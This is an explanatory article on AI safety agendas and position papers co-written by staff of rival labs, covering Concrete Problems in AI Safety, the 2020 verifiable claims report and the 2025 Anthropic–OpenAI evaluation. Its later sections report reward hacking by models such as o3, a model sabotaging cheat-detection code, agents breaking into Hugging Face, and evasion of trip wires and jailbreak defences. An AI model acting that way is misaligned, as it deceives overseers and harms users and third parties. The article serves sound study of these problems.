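# AI safety research agendas and position papers written jointly by researchers at competing labs

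## What a cross-lab safety paper is

A cross-lab safety paper is a paper about the risks of artificial intelligence whose authors include employees of at least two competing labs. A lab here means a company that develops the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta. Such papers date back to at least 2016, when *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues) described five research problems related to accidents in machine-learning systems. Three of its six authors worked at Google Brain, then Google's deep-learning group, one worked at OpenAI, and the other two were at Stanford and Berkeley. A later example is *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), which asks what happens if AI systems take over the work of improving AI. Its 22 authors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.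 The research institute GovAI posted the paper on 28 September 2026.

Such papers mostly do not report new experiments. Their authors say which problems matter, or what somebody ought to do about them.

### Models, rewards and evaluations

A model is a program whose behaviour comes from training rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Nearly all the models at issue are neural networks, which are large collections of adjustable numbers. Training changes these numbers bit by bit until the outputs improve by some measure. Developers therefore design the training process rather than the finished mechanism, and in almost all cases they do not understand that mechanism, as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). Much of the worry about AI safety starts from this lack of understanding. A large language model, the kind behind ChatGPT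 or Claude, is a neural network that learned from text and produces text.

In reinforcement learning, the designer supplies a reward, a score for what the model does, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. But the score may not capture what the designer wanted. Amodei and colleagues imagine an office-cleaning robot that earns reward when it finds no mess. The robot could get the same score by cleaning the office or by switching off its own vision.

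In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters judge a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and those predictions serve as the reward. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) says that with this method, nearly all the training pressure on a language model came from material that humans had written or rated. Newer "reasoning models" work through a problem in writing before answering, producing a text called a chain of thought. Developers train these models heavily on whether the final answer is right, regardless of how the model reached it.

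*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) divides evaluations, or tests of a trained model, into two kinds that matter for large-scale harm. A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model could cause extreme harm if somebody misused it or if it were misaligned, meaning that it pursued aims its developers and users had not given it. Testing whether a model can write a working cyberattack is one example. An alignment evaluation tests whether the model is inclined to use its abilities harmfully, for instance by launching a cyberattack unasked.

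### Four forms

*Concrete Problems* is a research agenda. It names problems, reviews earlier work on them and proposes experiments. An open-problems list is a research agenda for a single subfield, with a longer literature review and a list of unsolved questions. Sharkey and colleagues wrote one for mechanistic interpretability, the study of a neural network's internal workings. They sort the field's open questions into those about methods, applications, and the social and political setting of the work.

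A position paper argues for a view or a course of action. Shevlane and colleagues want developers to build evaluation into decisions about training and release. Chan and colleagues ask policymakers, among other things, to consider requiring companies to report how far AI has taken over their research. Brundage, Avin and colleagues call *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) a report, but it also belongs here because it ends with ten recommendations, each naming who should act, such as AI developers, standards bodies or government funders.

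A convened consensus report has a host who invites the participants, and its main appeal is that they agree. One example is the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which came out of a meeting of over 100 people from academia, industry and government on 26 April 2025.

These forms overlap. Korbak and colleagues give one part of their paper to questions for researchers and another to instructions for developers, so it is both an agenda and a position paper. Even *Concrete Problems* takes a position, namely that discussion of accidents is more productive when it concerns practical issues with current techniques than when it starts from superintelligence. The label depends on a paper's main emphasis, and people could reasonably label one or two of these papers differently.

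### What falls outside: the joint evaluation of 2025

Rival labs can also collaborate without writing a joint paper. In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran in-house safety tests on the other's public models, and each published its findings on 27 August. The exercise produced new facts about named products, which cross-lab papers usually lack.

In *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested four OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) alongside two of their own, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. They relied mainly on an auditing agent, a version of Claude that invented scenarios, played the user and held thousands of simulated conversations with the models. Another copy of Claude then scored the transcripts, usually without being told which model had produced them. The published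 averages combine about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns with 250 longer ones.

Anthropic's researchers found no model egregiously misaligned. OpenAI's o3 did at least as well as Anthropic's own models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse, and often helped a simulated user with plainly harmful projects, such as making drugs or planning an attack, after only a direct request. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily.

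The two Claude models ranked differently across OpenAI's (2025) tests. They were the best at obeying a developer's instructions when a user tried to talk them out of it, but weaker than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training. In tests for made-up facts, the Claude models declined to answer as much as 70% of the time, while OpenAI's reasoning models declined less often and made up more facts.

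These results are not a ranking of the models, and both companies warned against reading them as one. OpenAI's testers found some of their hardest prompts by attacking specific models, including OpenAI's own, and then reused those prompts on Claude, which made the test easier for Claude. Anthropic used Claude as the judge, and its scores depended on a fairly arbitrary set of 250 starting prompts. Each lab also chose its own questions.

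The two reports also have separate authors, whereas a cross-lab paper is a single text signed by researchers from rival labs. The teams exchanged results before publication to avoid misunderstandings, but Anthropic's eight authors are responsible for one report and OpenAI for the other. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) was fair in calling the tests joint, since they were planned together, but the reports were written separately.

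Most people who sign an open letter, such as the Pacing the Frontier letter, did not write it, but their signatures mean that they agree with it. Authorship of a cross-lab paper can instead mean that someone contributed without endorsing everything in it. Brundage and colleagues list people who contributed ideas or work, but state that, except for the five corresponding authors, inclusion "does not imply endorsement of all aspects of the report". Korbak and colleagues list 41 authors and, separately, four "expert endorsers".

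### Why rivals write together, and why they might not

The two posts of August 2025 state the motives most plainly. Bowman and colleagues say that much of the work on alignment evaluation happens inside companies, which publish it late or never, and that this leaves blind spots. They also say no single team can explore all the useful test designs. OpenAI likewise hoped that outside tests would expose gaps its own staff had missed. Companies have an interest in looking cooperative, so these statements deserve some skepticism, but the reasoning doesn't depend on their sincerity. A lab that learns how to prevent a kind of failure loses little if a competitor learns it too, and it may well gain, since a serious accident at one company would probably bring suspicion and regulation on all of them.

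Competition is another reason to write jointly. A developer that spends months on safety can fall behind one that does not. Among other things, Brundage and colleagues therefore want developers to be able to verify that their competitors follow good practice and do not cut corners. A joint paper cannot bind anyone to good practice, but it can describe a standard that staff at several labs have publicly accepted, which makes it a little easier for any one of them to argue for that standard at work.

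A shared list may also attract people from outside AI safety. Amodei and colleagues chose problems that were "ready for experimentation today" and suggested experiments, so that a machine-learning researcher with no interest in superintelligence could work on one. Organizers of the Singapore Conference on AI, which hosted the 2025 meeting, wanted research areas "broadly agreed to be valuable" so that research effort would achieve more.

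A paper's author list also adds to its credibility. Chan and colleagues propose new duties for the companies that employ some of them, so readers can't easily dismiss the proposals as the work of outsiders who don't know how labs operate. Nobody knows how much this influences policymakers.

Secrecy still limits what the labs share. Even in the joint evaluation, Anthropic's team could not use tests that required access to a model's private reasoning text. Chan and colleagues complain that much of the data governments need exists only inside the companies, yet their own figures for automation at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google come from published documents, even though insiders co-wrote the paper.

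Signing a joint paper can hurt an employer's reputation by linking its name to an unflattering claim. For example, Chan and colleagues, including OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, illustrate the loss of human control with an incident in which OpenAI's own agents hacked the company Hugging Face. Some papers therefore note that the authors speak only for themselves. Readers may also suspect a company of using the paper to improve its image. Brundage and colleagues report that critics were already accusing developers of "ethics washing" in 2020. Competition law also deters joint work, because an agreement between rivals to hold back a product can look like collusion whatever its purpose.

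These difficulties probably help explain the forms that joint writing takes. In the 2025 evaluation, each company had to relax safety filters for a competitor, which then published the results. An agenda can rest entirely on published literature, and a position paper needs little more than that literature and some agreement.

### The seven cases

The table counts an author as lab staff if any listed affiliation is a lab. It leaves out Intel, which had one author on the 2020 report, because Intel is mainly a chipmaker.

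| Date | Paper | Authors | Of whom lab staff | Labs represented | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2016 | Amodei and colleagues | 6 | 4 | Google, OpenAI | Research agenda |
| April 2020 | Brundage and colleagues | 59 | 15 | OpenAI, Google | Position paper |
| May 2023 | Shevlane and colleagues | 21 | 13 | Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic | Position paper |
| January 2025 | Sharkey and colleagues | 29 | 5 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind | Open-problems list |
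| May 2025; second edition 2026 | Singapore AI Safety Institute | Over 100 participants (2025) | Not stated | "Industry"; the institute's announcement names no labs | Convened consensus report |
| July 2025 | Korbak and colleagues | 41 | 24 | Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon | Position paper |
| September 2026 | Chan and colleagues | 22 | 4 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft | Position paper |

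Lab staff are a majority on only three of the six papers whose authors can be counted. On the other three, academics and people from non-profits heavily outnumber them, so calling those "papers by rival labs" would be misleading.

Every case raises two questions, how the paper was made and what happened afterward. The first covers who brought the authors together and managed the draft, what their employers allowed, and what being listed as an author commits someone to. For the second, later work or practice counts as uptake if it does what the paper asked for, whether or not the paper caused it. Causation is usually the hard part to establish, because a researcher who signs a recommendation may already have been planning to carry it out.

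## Concrete Problems in AI Safety (2016)

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety", the first of the seven papers, began when Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, who had desks next to each other at Google Brain, decided to write down some open problems in AI safety. No outside body convened the work. Four others joined them: Dan Mané of Google Brain, John Schulman of OpenAI, Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford and Paul Christiano of Berkeley.

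In an interview with Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, published by the Future of Life Institute as *Transcript* (Conn, 2016), Amodei explained how the paper came about. He knew from his work on speech recognition that a system could do very well on clear, unaccented speech and terribly on anything else. When he looked for research on such failures, he found a fair amount, but it was scattered across the literature and often concerned a single application. He wanted to review this work and set out what to do next in one document.

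Years later, Anthropic's founders, who include Amodei and Olah, described the paper's origins less formally in a recorded conversation. Amodei joked that he had been procrastinating on another project. Another speaker, apparently Olah, called the paper "almost a kind of political project". As the founders remember it, many researchers did not take safety seriously at the time, so the plan was to collect problems that most people would accept as reasonable and to find credible authors at several institutions. The same speaker recalled talking to about 20 researchers at Google Brain to build support for publishing.

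Google seems to have readily supported publication. Amodei and colleagues thank the Google Brain team for encouraging them to publish, and Google announced the paper on its research blog. They include no note that they speak only for themselves. Within days, the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy recommended the paper as a guide to the research it hoped to fund. The recommendation was useful publicity but hardly an independent review, since Open Philanthropy disclosed that four of the six authors were its friends and technical advisors.

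### Accidents instead of superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky greatly influenced public discussion of AI risk in 2016. Both worried about machines far more capable than people. In Conn's transcript, Amodei calls their work thought-provoking but says that machine-learning researchers should for now stick to existing kinds of system. In the Google blog post *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah (2016) described most earlier discussion as "very hypothetical and speculative".

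"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is about accidents, which Amodei and colleagues define as unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from the poor design of real-world AI systems. They expected accidents to matter more as systems learned by acting in the world, worked in more complicated surroundings and controlled things directly. A program that runs an industrial process can do more harm than a speech recognizer that only produces text, because it can cause damage before anyone steps in.

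"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" restates some older worries in plainer language. It points out that a capable agent could tamper with the sensor that computes its reward, and that if a person supplies the reward, the agent has an incentive to coerce or harm that person. It also suggests "trip wires", which are weaknesses planted to expose any agent that exploits them, but admits that a sufficiently capable agent might spot the trap and misbehave less visibly. Readers of Bostrom would have recognized all of these ideas, but the paper dropped the requirement to believe in superintelligence before starting work on them.

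### Five ways for a cleaning robot to go wrong

The authors sort accidents by where in the design process the mistake happens, and illustrate each with a robot that cleans an office.

Sometimes the designer writes down the wrong objective, so that even a perfect learner with unlimited data would do harm. One possible result is a *negative side effect*, which happens when the objective covers one task and leaves out everything else. A robot rewarded only for moving a box will knock over a vase if that is quicker. The other is *reward hacking*, where the robot finds an easy way to score well that defeats the purpose of the score. If the designer rewards heavy use of bleach because it goes along with a clean office, the robot can score well by pouring bleach down the drain.

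Amodei and colleagues attribute reward hacking to a few causes that recur in very different systems, not just to careless designers. An agent usually sees only part of the world, so its reward rests on imperfect perception. A measure that tracks success under ordinary conditions can stop doing so once an agent optimizes hard for it, an effect known as Goodhart's law. The more complicated the agent, the more likely it is that an exploitable bug exists. If the paper's account is right, reward hacking is a research topic, and more careful design will not eliminate it.

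The designer may instead know the right objective but find it impractical to check in every case, a problem called *scalable oversight*. The robot should throw away candy wrappers and keep stray cellphones. It could get every case right by asking everyone in the office about every object, but people wouldn't want a robot that asked so many questions. It has to learn from a few answers and work out the other cases itself. The paper proposes experiments in which an agent sees its reward in only 10% of its practice runs, to test whether it can still learn nearly as fast as one that always sees it.

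In the remaining cases the objective is right, but the robot does harm because it has not learned enough. *Safe exploration* is the problem of keeping the robot from trying dangerous things while it learns. It can experiment with mopping techniques, for example, but should not put a wet mop into an electrical outlet. A designer can guard against known dangers in advance, as engineers do when they program a robot helicopter to climb whenever it gets too close to an object, but this works only if the dangers are few and all of them are known.

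*Distributional shift* is a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it later encounters. A robot that learned to clean factory floors may, with complete confidence, use chemicals that ruin an office. Statisticians have a partial remedy for cases where the right answer for any given input x stays the same. They estimate performance in use by weighting each training example by p*(x)/p₀(x), where p₀ is the distribution of training inputs and p* is the distribution in use, so that examples resembling the new conditions count for more. But when the two distributions are far apart, a few examples get very large weights and the estimate becomes useless. The assumption that the right answers stay the same also can't be tested without labeled examples from the new setting, and if it is false, the system can fail without warning.

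### The vase, worked through

A robot might damage many things in a room as a side effect of its task, including vases, sockets and walls, and nobody can list them all. The designer therefore can't prevent all such damage by subtracting points for each item broken. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" instead looks for a general penalty on changing the environment.

An invented example shows how large the penalty must be. If the robot earns 10 points for delivering the box and loses 1 point per step, the straight route, which takes 2 steps and breaks the vase, scores 10 − 2 = 8. Walking round the vase takes 6 steps and scores 10 − 6 = 4, so the robot breaks the vase. A penalty of p for the breakage lowers the straight route's score to 8 − p, which is less than 4 only if p is greater than 4.

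A general penalty can replace the specific one. The naive version is the distance d(sᵢ, s₀) between the room's present state, sᵢ, and its initial state, s₀. Amodei and colleagues note that this makes the agent resist every change, including natural ones and those other people make. To use invented numbers again, if somebody puts a cup on the table, which adds 5 to the distance, and the robot can remove it in 2 steps, the robot gains 3 points by doing so.

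The naive penalty also counts the delivered box, because the box has moved. Suppose that distance is the number of objects that have changed, and the robot loses w points for each. Breaking the vase changes two objects and scores 8 − 2w. Walking round changes only the box and scores 4 − w. Standing still scores 0. The robot does best by breaking the vase if w is below 4 and by standing still if w is above 4, and at exactly 4 the three options tie. No value of w makes walking round better than both alternatives. To do that, the measure would have to treat a broken vase as a bigger change than a moved box, and the designer was hoping not to have to specify judgements of that kind.

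A better idea is to base the penalty on how the future under the robot's policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, differs from what would have happened anyway. The authors represent this baseline with a hypothetical policy called π_null, under which the robot acts very passively and perhaps just stands there. The robot isn't penalized for leaving the cup on the table, because the person would have put it there whatever the robot did. It is still penalized for breaking the vase, which would otherwise have stayed whole.

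But passive behavior is hard to define. If a robot carrying a heavy box across a room suddenly stops exerting itself, the effect is drastic because it drops the box. Using that as the baseline would make the damage seem normal. The authors suggest instead using a known safe policy as the baseline, even a slow one, and improving on it, though someone then has to supply that policy. Even with a baseline, what counts as a change depends on how the room is described. A spinning fan can be either a constant feature or a never-ending series of changes.

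*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* also considers penalizing influence, so that the robot would avoid bringing a bucket of water into a room full of electronics even if it had no use for the water there. An existing measure called empowerment captures how precisely an agent can control what happens to it and its surroundings, but not how large its effects could be. A button that cuts the power to a million homes counts as a single bit because the agent can only press it or not press it. An agent that wanted to lower its empowerment might also smash the vase to remove the option of smashing it later.

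### What researchers did with the list

In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), Leike, Martic and colleagues at DeepMind built test environments for several of these problems. Each environment is a small grid with a reward that the agent sees and a hidden performance score that also reflects the designer's unstated wishes. In the environment for side effects, a box blocks the way to the goal. An agent that takes the shorter route pushes the box into a corner permanently, while a slightly longer route leaves it movable. The team tested two standard learning algorithms, and neither solved the set of environments satisfactorily.

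The box in the corner suggests an answer to the difficulty about weights, which is to penalize irreversible changes. The penalty would apply to breaking a vase but not to moving a box that can be moved back. Krakovna and colleagues (2018), also at DeepMind, penalized an agent for making situations harder to reach than they would have been under a baseline. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, penalized changes in the agent's ability to pursue other goals. These methods made progress on the problem as the 2016 paper had posed it, but they still need a baseline and were tested in games.

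Work on oversight had much larger consequences. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Amodei, Leike and others at OpenAI and DeepMind showed people pairs of short video clips of an agent and asked which was better, instead of writing a reward function. A second model learned to assign rewards from the answers. If it gives one clip a total reward of a and the other a total of b, it predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability eᵃ/(eᵃ + eᵇ), which is about 73% for totals of 3 and 2. Training adjusts the rewards until the predictions match people's choices, and the agent then learns from the predicted rewards. People had to judge less than 1% of the agent's behavior, and a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons.

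This method is very close to one of the 2016 proposals, which was to train a model to predict the reward and use its estimates wherever the real reward is missing. It also ran into reward hacking, another of the five problems. In one of OpenAI's trials, a simulated hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it merely appeared to the human judge to be grasping the object.

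The method became reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers later used to train chatbots. One of Anthropic's founders says it was the "whole reason" OpenAI built larger language models, since the earlier ones were not capable enough for it to work. That is probably an exaggeration, but the safety agenda and the commercial products are closely connected. It is less clear whether the 2016 paper caused any of this, because its discussion of oversight draws heavily on an informal essay that Christiano had already written.

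In 2021, Schulman and Steinhardt joined Dan Hendrycks and Nicholas Carlini in writing *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, which they presented as a revised and expanded list of concrete problems, drawn up with the benefit of hindsight. It is itself a small cross-lab paper, since Carlini worked at Google, Schulman at OpenAI, and Hendrycks and Steinhardt at Berkeley. The paper groups its problems under robustness, monitoring, alignment and "systemic safety", which means using machine learning to reduce dangers around AI systems, such as cyberattacks.

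Hendrycks and colleagues added problems that the earlier list had lacked. They wanted researchers to scan models for hidden and hazardous capabilities, because large language models had begun to show abilities that their developers had not foreseen. They also asked for models whose statements accurately reflect their knowledge, and for ways to detect malicious use, which Amodei and colleagues had mentioned only as a related topic. Reward hacking reappears as "proxy gaming". It had a well-known example by then, a boat-racing program that scored highly while going the wrong way, catching fire and ramming other boats. Safe exploration no longer has its own heading.

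### Which problems are still alive

Of the problems the paper describes, reward hacking most clearly persists. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 cheated in about 30% of its attempts at one set of research-engineering tasks. In one task, o3 was supposed to speed up a program, but it instead found the answer that the scoring software had already computed and submitted that. When METR asked o3 ten times whether the user had intended this kind of behavior, it answered no every time.

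That last result does not fit the 2016 view of the problem. In Conn's transcript, Amodei describes the learning systems of the time as literal-minded and lacking common sense, somewhat like small children. The robot breaks the vase because it was never taught that vases matter. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about what people value, and Anthropic's founders recall being excited about them for that reason. But o3 cheated even though it could state what the user wanted. Being able to state the intended goal is evidently not enough to prevent cheating if training rewards something else.

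Models that learn reward hacking may also misbehave in other ways. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic gave a model documents about ways to cheat and then trained it on programming tasks where those tricks worked. The model learned to cheat, and when the researchers later asked it to help with code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work about 12% of the time. Because they had set the model up to discover the tricks, the 12% figure is weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary training, but the experiment does show that the damage can spread beyond the original task. Reward hacking remains a problem in 2026. METR judged that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were mainly trying to find out how their test was scored.

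Scalable oversight also remains an active problem, because models now produce more work than people can check. In a routine example, Anthropic used one copy of Claude to grade thousands of transcripts in the 2025 joint evaluation. The 2016 question of how far a quick judge can substitute for a careful one applies there. Distributional shift has become part of general research on robustness.

The other two problems have become less prominent, though it is hard to say by how much. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers and found a substantial literature on unsafe exploration, larger than the one on adversarial attacks. Most of it concerns reinforcement learning, often for controlling physical or simulated machines. Their search ended in November 2023 and largely left out the unreviewed papers in which labs publish much of their safety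 work, so it cannot establish what the labs study now. Control engineers seem to have kept working on safe exploration while the labs moved on to language models.

As for side effects, in 2021 Hendrycks and colleagues gave unintended consequences their highest mark for neglect and their lowest for tractability. General penalties like those described above have not become a standard part of training language models. Side effects remain a practical concern, since an AI agent with access to a company's files can delete the wrong ones. But developers now mostly rely on the model's judgment about what a user would object to and on limits to what it may access or change.

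The speaker in Anthropic's conversation who seems to be Olah, one of the paper's authors, says that the list has not held up that well and that these were "not really the right problems", though he thinks the paper mattered as an exercise in building consensus. His assessment seems too modest, at least for reward hacking and oversight.

### Would better objectives have saved anyone?

Raji and Dobbe (2024) make a more fundamental criticism in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, arguing that real accidents mostly do not happen the way the list suggests. They tested three of the five problems (safe exploration, side effects and scalable oversight) against actual cases. Their short workshop paper cites nothing published after 2020, so it does not cover chatbots.

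Raji and Dobbe's best example is the Uber test car that killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. They argue that people failed to use an existing safety feature, though the crash looks like a textbook failure of exploration, with an unfinished system learning on public roads. The car's software did not identify a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk, and the human operator was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could review operators' behavior to guard against inattention, but rarely did, and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates such crashes in the United States, blamed an "inadequate safety culture". Raji and Dobbe make the same argument about a fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016, in which the driver could have overridden the car at any time but relied on it too much to do so.

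They also object to the assumption that designers mean well. A list of accidents leaves out harms that a company knowingly accepts. Netflix, for example, released customers' viewing records for a contest to improve its recommendations, and a class action over privacy followed. The company stood to gain, and the harm fell on people who had no say in the design.

Amodei and colleagues could answer that they never claimed to cover everything. They define accidents as unintended, name privacy and fairness as separate problems that deserve urgent work, and say that solving side effects would not replace testing or careful thought about each product. The Netflix case therefore falls outside their subject. The Uber case is partly inside it, because software that cannot recognize a pedestrian in an unusual place is an example of distributional shift, one of the two problems that Raji and Dobbe did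 not examine. If the car had braked, the operator's phone would not have mattered. Another of Raji and Dobbe's cases supports the original scheme. IBM's Watson system for cancer treatment learned from guidelines and journal articles because privacy law barred it from using patient records, and doctors did not trust the results. Under the paper's account of scalable oversight, such a failure is expected when a convenient substitute replaces the real objective.

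Even so, if a company does not use the safeguards it has, better objectives will prevent some accidents but will not address the cause of others. The 2016 paper offers advice for researchers but none for managers or regulators, whom several later cross-lab papers address directly.

### Where the authors went

Two of the paper's authors, Amodei and Olah, moved from Google to OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic. Amodei had already joined OpenAI when Conn published the interview with him that August. He became vice president of research there and now runs Anthropic, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*. In the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic*, the company's founders cited the 2016 paper as one of the projects their team had already worked on together.

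Schulman stayed at OpenAI until 2024, spent about half a year at Anthropic, and then left for Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up led by OpenAI's former chief technology officer. Christiano worked at OpenAI until 2021, founded the non-profit Alignment Research Center, and became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute in 2024. Steinhardt became a professor at Berkeley. Mané left Google and worked on open-source software.

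At least four of the six worked at OpenAI at some point, and three at Anthropic. They were colleagues, former colleagues or friends for much of the time that their employers were competing, which makes joint work between labs less surprising. These connections were still active in late 2022, when a founder of Anthropic, apparently Amodei, discussed with Christiano whether a developer should at some point stop enlarging its models until it had solved certain safety problems. They settled on a series of thresholds, each with its own tests and precautions. Christiano, by then outside the labs, took on the design of the scheme because they thought rivals would be less likely to adopt one from a single company.

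## The verifiable claims report (2020)

In April 2020, Brundage and colleagues asked how outsiders could find out whether an AI company was being careful. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had given researchers problems to work on but offered outsiders no way to do this. More than 80 AI organizations, including Google, OpenAI and Microsoft, had already published ethics principles, but these were not binding, and it was often unclear what they required in practice. People outside a company could rarely see enough of its work to judge whether it followed them.

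The report compares AI with air travel. Passengers trust an aircraft maker because laws, institutions and technology keep flying safe, and the maker's publicity about safety has little effect on that trust. A footnote acknowledges that recent crashes had shown the limits of that system. AI had nothing comparable, so the report looks for ways developers could give outsiders evidence for their claims.

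The report asks developers to make verifiable claims, which are statements precise enough that evidence can count for or against them. One of its examples of a claim developers might make is a promise to "act in a way that aligns with society's interests", though it is hard to imagine what would refute that. A claim about how a company uses its customers' data is easier to test. The report asks for enough evidence to make a claim look likely or unlikely, not for mathematical proof, because the proof techniques available at the time didn't work on neural networks of realistic size.

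### Why rivals need to check each other

Competitors need such evidence as much as users do, because a developer that suspects its rivals of cutting corners has a reason to do the same. Brundage and colleagues see the same problem in arms control, where a state that cannot observe its adversaries may assume they are cheating and secretly develop the banned weapon too.

In an example with invented payoffs, two labs each choose between testing a model thoroughly and rushing it out. If both test, each gets 3, and if both rush, each gets 1. If only one tests, it gets 0 and the other gets 2. A lab that thinks its rival will test with probability p expects 3p from testing and 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p from rushing, so testing is better when p is above one half. Evidence that raises the lab's estimate of p from 40% to 60% leads it to test instead of rush, without changing its aims.

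This works only because rushing past a careful rival is worth less than 3. If it were worth 4, the lab would expect 4p + (1 − p) = 1 + 3p from rushing, which is always more than 3p. It would then rush whatever it learned about its rival, and only a change in the payoffs, such as a legal penalty, could stop it. "Toward Trustworthy AI Development" accepts that verification alone is not enough and that governments and standards bodies must also align developers' incentives with the public interest. How much its proposals could achieve without such help depends on which example is closer to the real AI market, which is hard to tell.

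### Institutions, software and hardware

Each of the report's ten recommendations concerns a mechanism for producing or checking evidence. Four of the mechanisms are institutional, including third-party auditing. An outside auditor can inspect confidential material and tell the public whether a company's statements are true, without revealing trade secrets or personal data. But somebody has to pay for the audits, and in 2020 there were no established methods for auditing AI. The report raises the possibility of a "regulatory market", in which a government decides what outcomes it wants and private organizations compete to design and carry out the oversight.

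The other institutional mechanisms help expose problems. A red team attacks its own organization's systems to find weaknesses before an enemy does. A bounty pays outsiders for reporting bias or safety problems, which they might otherwise take to the press. Incident sharing lets developers learn from each other's failures, but a company that reports a failure bears all the embarrassment while other developers benefit. The report therefore suggests that a neutral body collect reports under a confidentiality agreement and remove the company's name.

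One software mechanism is the audit trail, which is roughly a flight recorder for an AI system. A second, interpretability research, can show that a model gives right answers for bad reasons. For example, an image classifier may recognize wolves by the snow behind them, in which case it will probably misjudge other snowy pictures. "Toward Trustworthy AI Development" warns that a clear explanation can also be false, and would then create unwarranted trust in the system. The third software mechanism is a group of techniques for training models on sensitive data without exposing it.

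The report covers hardware partly because chips are physical objects that people can count and track, while code and data are easy to copy. If an auditor knows how much computing power a company has and how much its declared projects used, a large difference may point to an undeclared project. This requires a common way of measuring computing power, which did not exist at the time. A simple count of operations can mislead because calculations on 8-bit numbers need different hardware from those on 64-bit numbers. The report also calls for chips with built-in security features, and for computing power for academics, who have less financial interest in the result when they check a company's claims.

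### One claim, from statement to evidence

In Appendix III, Brundage and colleagues borrow a scheme that engineers use to argue that a nuclear plant or an aircraft is safe. A *claim* is a statement somebody wants others to accept, usually about a property of a system. *Evidence* is the material that supports it, such as test results or a formal analysis. An *argument* is the reasoning that links the evidence to the claim. Large claims usually rest on smaller ones, called subclaims, and a claim without justification is an assumption.

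One of the sample claims in the appendix is "We will adhere to the data usage protocols we have specified". The report does not work through this claim, but other parts of it contain most of what is needed to do so. Suppose a company translates confidential documents. Its protocol says that it will use them only to produce translations and improve its translation model, and that no employee will be able to read them. To support the claim, the company has to show that only approved software handles the documents, that this software does only what the protocol allows, and that the improved model does not reveal the documents' contents.

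Evidence for the subclaim about approved software can come from a secure enclave, an isolated area of a chip that protects its contents from the rest of the machine. The chip uses a secret key to sign a fingerprint of the program running inside. The customer's computer checks the signature, compares the fingerprint with that of the company's published program, and sends the documents only if the two match. The argument assumes that the chip works as designed, but researchers have managed to break its protections in some cases.

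If the company publishes the software's code, outsiders can read it to check whether the software obeys the protocol. An audit trail records each use of a document, and if the record is complete, an auditor can compare it with the protocol. Google's Project Oak, still in development in 2020, attached a policy to each piece of data. An enclave would pass the data on only after checking that the receiving enclave would enforce the same policy. Some promises still cannot be formally verified, such as a promise not to use data commercially.

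The model itself may still leak information, because neural networks sometimes memorize parts of their training data. Differential privacy limits this by adding random noise. The report's example is a survey in which each person flips a coin. Those who get heads answer honestly, and those who get tails flip again to decide between yes and no. If a share s of the population would honestly say yes, the expected share of yes answers is s/2 + 1/4, so a result of 40% suggests that s is 30%.

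An individual yes reveals much less. Someone whose honest answer is yes will say yes with probability 3/4, and someone whose honest answer is no will say yes with probability 1/4, a ratio of 3. Differential privacy caps the factor by which one person's data can change the probability of any result. The cap is written e^ε, so ε in the survey is ln 3, or about 1.1. A lower ε would mean more privacy and a less accurate estimate. If a translation company publishes its ε, an auditor can check that claim against the training code. The guarantee covers only what one customer's documents add, so if a firm's contracts resemble everybody else's, the model may still learn what they typically contain from other customers' documents.

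All this supports a narrow promise about documents. It would not show that the company respects its customers' privacy in general, let alone that it develops AI responsibly. The report acknowledges that narrow properties are easier to verify, while the public tends to care more about general ones. It also notes that nobody may check a claim even when checking is possible, and that the people a company harms may lack the power to act if a claim turns out to be false.

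### How 59 people wrote it

The project began with a white paper about different aspects of trust in AI development. Some of the report's eventual authors then held a workshop in San Francisco in April 2019 for experts from universities, industry labs and civil society. Brundage and colleagues list 35 attendees, including Chris Olah and Paul Christiano, who co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" but not the new report.

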